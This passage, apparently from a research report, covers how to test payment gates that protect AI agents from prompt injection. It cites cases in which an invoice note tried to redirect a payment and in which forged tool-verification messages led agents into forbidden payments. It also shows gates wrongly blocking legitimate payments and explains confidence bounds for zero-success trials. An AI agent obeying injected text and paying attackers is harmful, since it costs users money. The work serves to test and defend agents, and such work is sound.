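An attack that fails without a payment gate can't show that the gate works. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested such a gate with two current models on 20 pairs of tasks and injections per condition. No attack succeeded with or without the gate, because the models resisted them. The gate did block seven harmful calls that the models made, which is better evidence that it works.

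A test can also show zero successful attacks because the agent does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on one model under its default instructions, but the researchers found that the agent often put off financial actions that lacked details. To test the attacks fairly, they then told the agent that it had enough information to act. In a bill-paying test in *GreyZone* (2026), an invoice contained a note meant to redirect the payment, and the attack counted as successful only if a new transfer to the attacker appeared in the account. The conversation ended before the assistant submitted any payment. The testers were right not to count this as a success, but it doesn't show that the assistant would have refused to pay the attacker.

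Sending harmful requests directly to the gate, as in the invoice example, avoids both problems. Testers should still run some attacks through the complete system, because a direct test won't reveal a route around the gate.

A seller who leaves crashed runs out of its results should also report the worst case, in which all of them caused harm. Singh and Srinivasa planned 12 attack runs against a guard combined with a sandbox and a program that sent approved requests, but errors left only seven that they could score. They found harm in two of the seven and point out that the total would have been seven of 12 if the missing five had also caused harm.

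### Who writes the attacks

Designers tend to think of the attacks they have already prepared for. An outside audit of Proof-Gated Signing exposed a flaw that the designer's own tests had missed. Ghosh recommends a future test with attacks written by people who haven't seen the gate, so that the designer can't choose attacks the gate happens to stop.

A separate group of testers should know exactly how the gate works and be free to change their approach after each refusal. Replayed attacks don't allow this. The people in Uchibeke's contest could adapt their messages to the agent they were talking to, but the 14 models were tested with recordings of those messages. The adaptive attack on NOMOS went a little further by asserting the facts that the rules check, such as that the user had approved the payment. However, Yu and colleagues wrote that attack themselves and describe it as an internal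 stress test, not an independent attack.

Results should be available for each type of attack, because a real attacker will use the type that works. The 140 forbidden payments in Uchibeke's test amount to 0.18% of the runs without a gate. But some attackers had forged a message to make it look as if a tool had already verified the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed those conversations in full, the agents made a forbidden payment in 111 of 1,441 runs, or 7.7%. The gate stopped all of these payments because it checked the recipient itself and ignored the conversation.

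### The cost to legitimate payments

A gate that refuses every payment would pass all the security tests so far. Uchibeke's test can't measure how often the gate it evaluated would refuse a legitimate payment, because every request in the test came from an attack.

A small formatting detail can make a control refuse many legitimate messages. In one experiment, Singh and Srinivasa used a gate that allowed only a few exact messages to leave the system. It stopped both attacks but also refused both legitimate reports, because the agent had written the line break in a different form. When they changed the gate to accept several forms of line break, it let both reports through and still stopped both attacks. The formatting rule that caused the refusals had nothing to do with security. Two runs of each kind are too few to estimate how common such refusals are, but the experiment shows why a reviewer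 should check the reason for each one.

A company can check whether a gate would block legitimate actions before switching it on. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded work through draft rules and counted the actions each rule would have refused. One rule, for a telephone company's customer service agent, had passed every automatic check of its structure but would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully. The company with the invoice agent could also run the last year's payments through its gate. If the gate refuses 30 genuine payments out of 400, someone will have to handle those 30 by hand or loosen the rules, and the reviewer should test the loosened version.

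### What zero successes in 288 trials means

The NOMOS gate let no payment reach the attacker in 288 trials. If attacks actually succeed with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that is still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 288 trials this gives 1.03%. So even if the trials were independent, about one attack in a hundred could still succeed.

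They weren't fully independent. Yu and colleagues combined 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals and ran each combination twice. If the outcome depends mostly on the task or the goal, repeating it adds little information. The limit rises quickly as the number of independent trials falls:

| What counts as one independent trial | Trials | Highest success rate consistent with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 288 | 1.0% |
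| Every combination of task and goal | 144 | 2.1% |
| Every user task | 16 | 17% |
| Every attacker goal | 9 | 28% |

The last two rows are extreme because they treat all the runs with one task or one goal as a single trial. The true figure is somewhere between them and the first row, but the data don't show where. Uchibeke makes a similar correction. Treating all 69,297 runs with the gate as independent gives a limit of 0.0043%, but the attacks came from only 790 sessions with human attackers. Uchibeke prefers the limit based on sessions, which is 0.38%. Wang reports that a gate refused 35 combinations of attack and policy, but warns that these reused the same few attacks.

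These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. None of the NOMOS trials let the attacker add a payee to the account's history, for example, so they give no upper limit on how often that would work. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so an attack that exploits a gap in it may succeed on every attempt.

Testing a fixed rule at its boundaries is more useful than repeating the same attack. The invoice agent's reviewer should try payments of $500.00 and $500.01, two payments on either side of midnight, a negative amount, a missing account number and a supplier whose name differs by one letter. If the rule is short, the reviewer can also read the code and check every case. Running many trials is more useful for parts whose behaviour varies, such as the model and the people who approve payments.

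### General frameworks

Security teams may already use a general checklist such as Microsoft's STRIDE, which lists six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Applying it to the invoice agent raises questions that the seven capabilities don't directly cover. Could the manager later deny having approved a payment (repudiation)? Could the agent reveal what the company pays its suppliers (information disclosure)? Could someone use up the daily cap each morning so that real bills go unpaid (denial of service)?

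STRIDE doesn't cover how much money an attacker can take, and it can miss attacks that break no rule. If a listed supplier sends five inflated bills for $400, the supplier hasn't impersonated anyone, altered a record or gained extra access.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a Top 10 for agentic applications. It includes threats specific to agents, such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory, so it is a good source of attacks for the first capability. It covers all kinds of agents, so a wallet's owner still has to work out what each threat could cost. The Frontier Model Forum lists the OWASP guidance among the industry's shared efforts, but says many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks or methods for testing against attackers.

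Mao and colleagues argue that existing frameworks poorly describe agents that trade and make payments, because an attack can begin in the text a model reads and end in a payment network or a market. Their survey adds market manipulation, trust between agents and compliance with financial regulation to the list of concerns, and describes 12 routes by which an attack can spread between layers. They mark three of these routes as more speculative because few published cases or experiments support them directly. A reviewer with limited time should start with the routes that attackers have already used.
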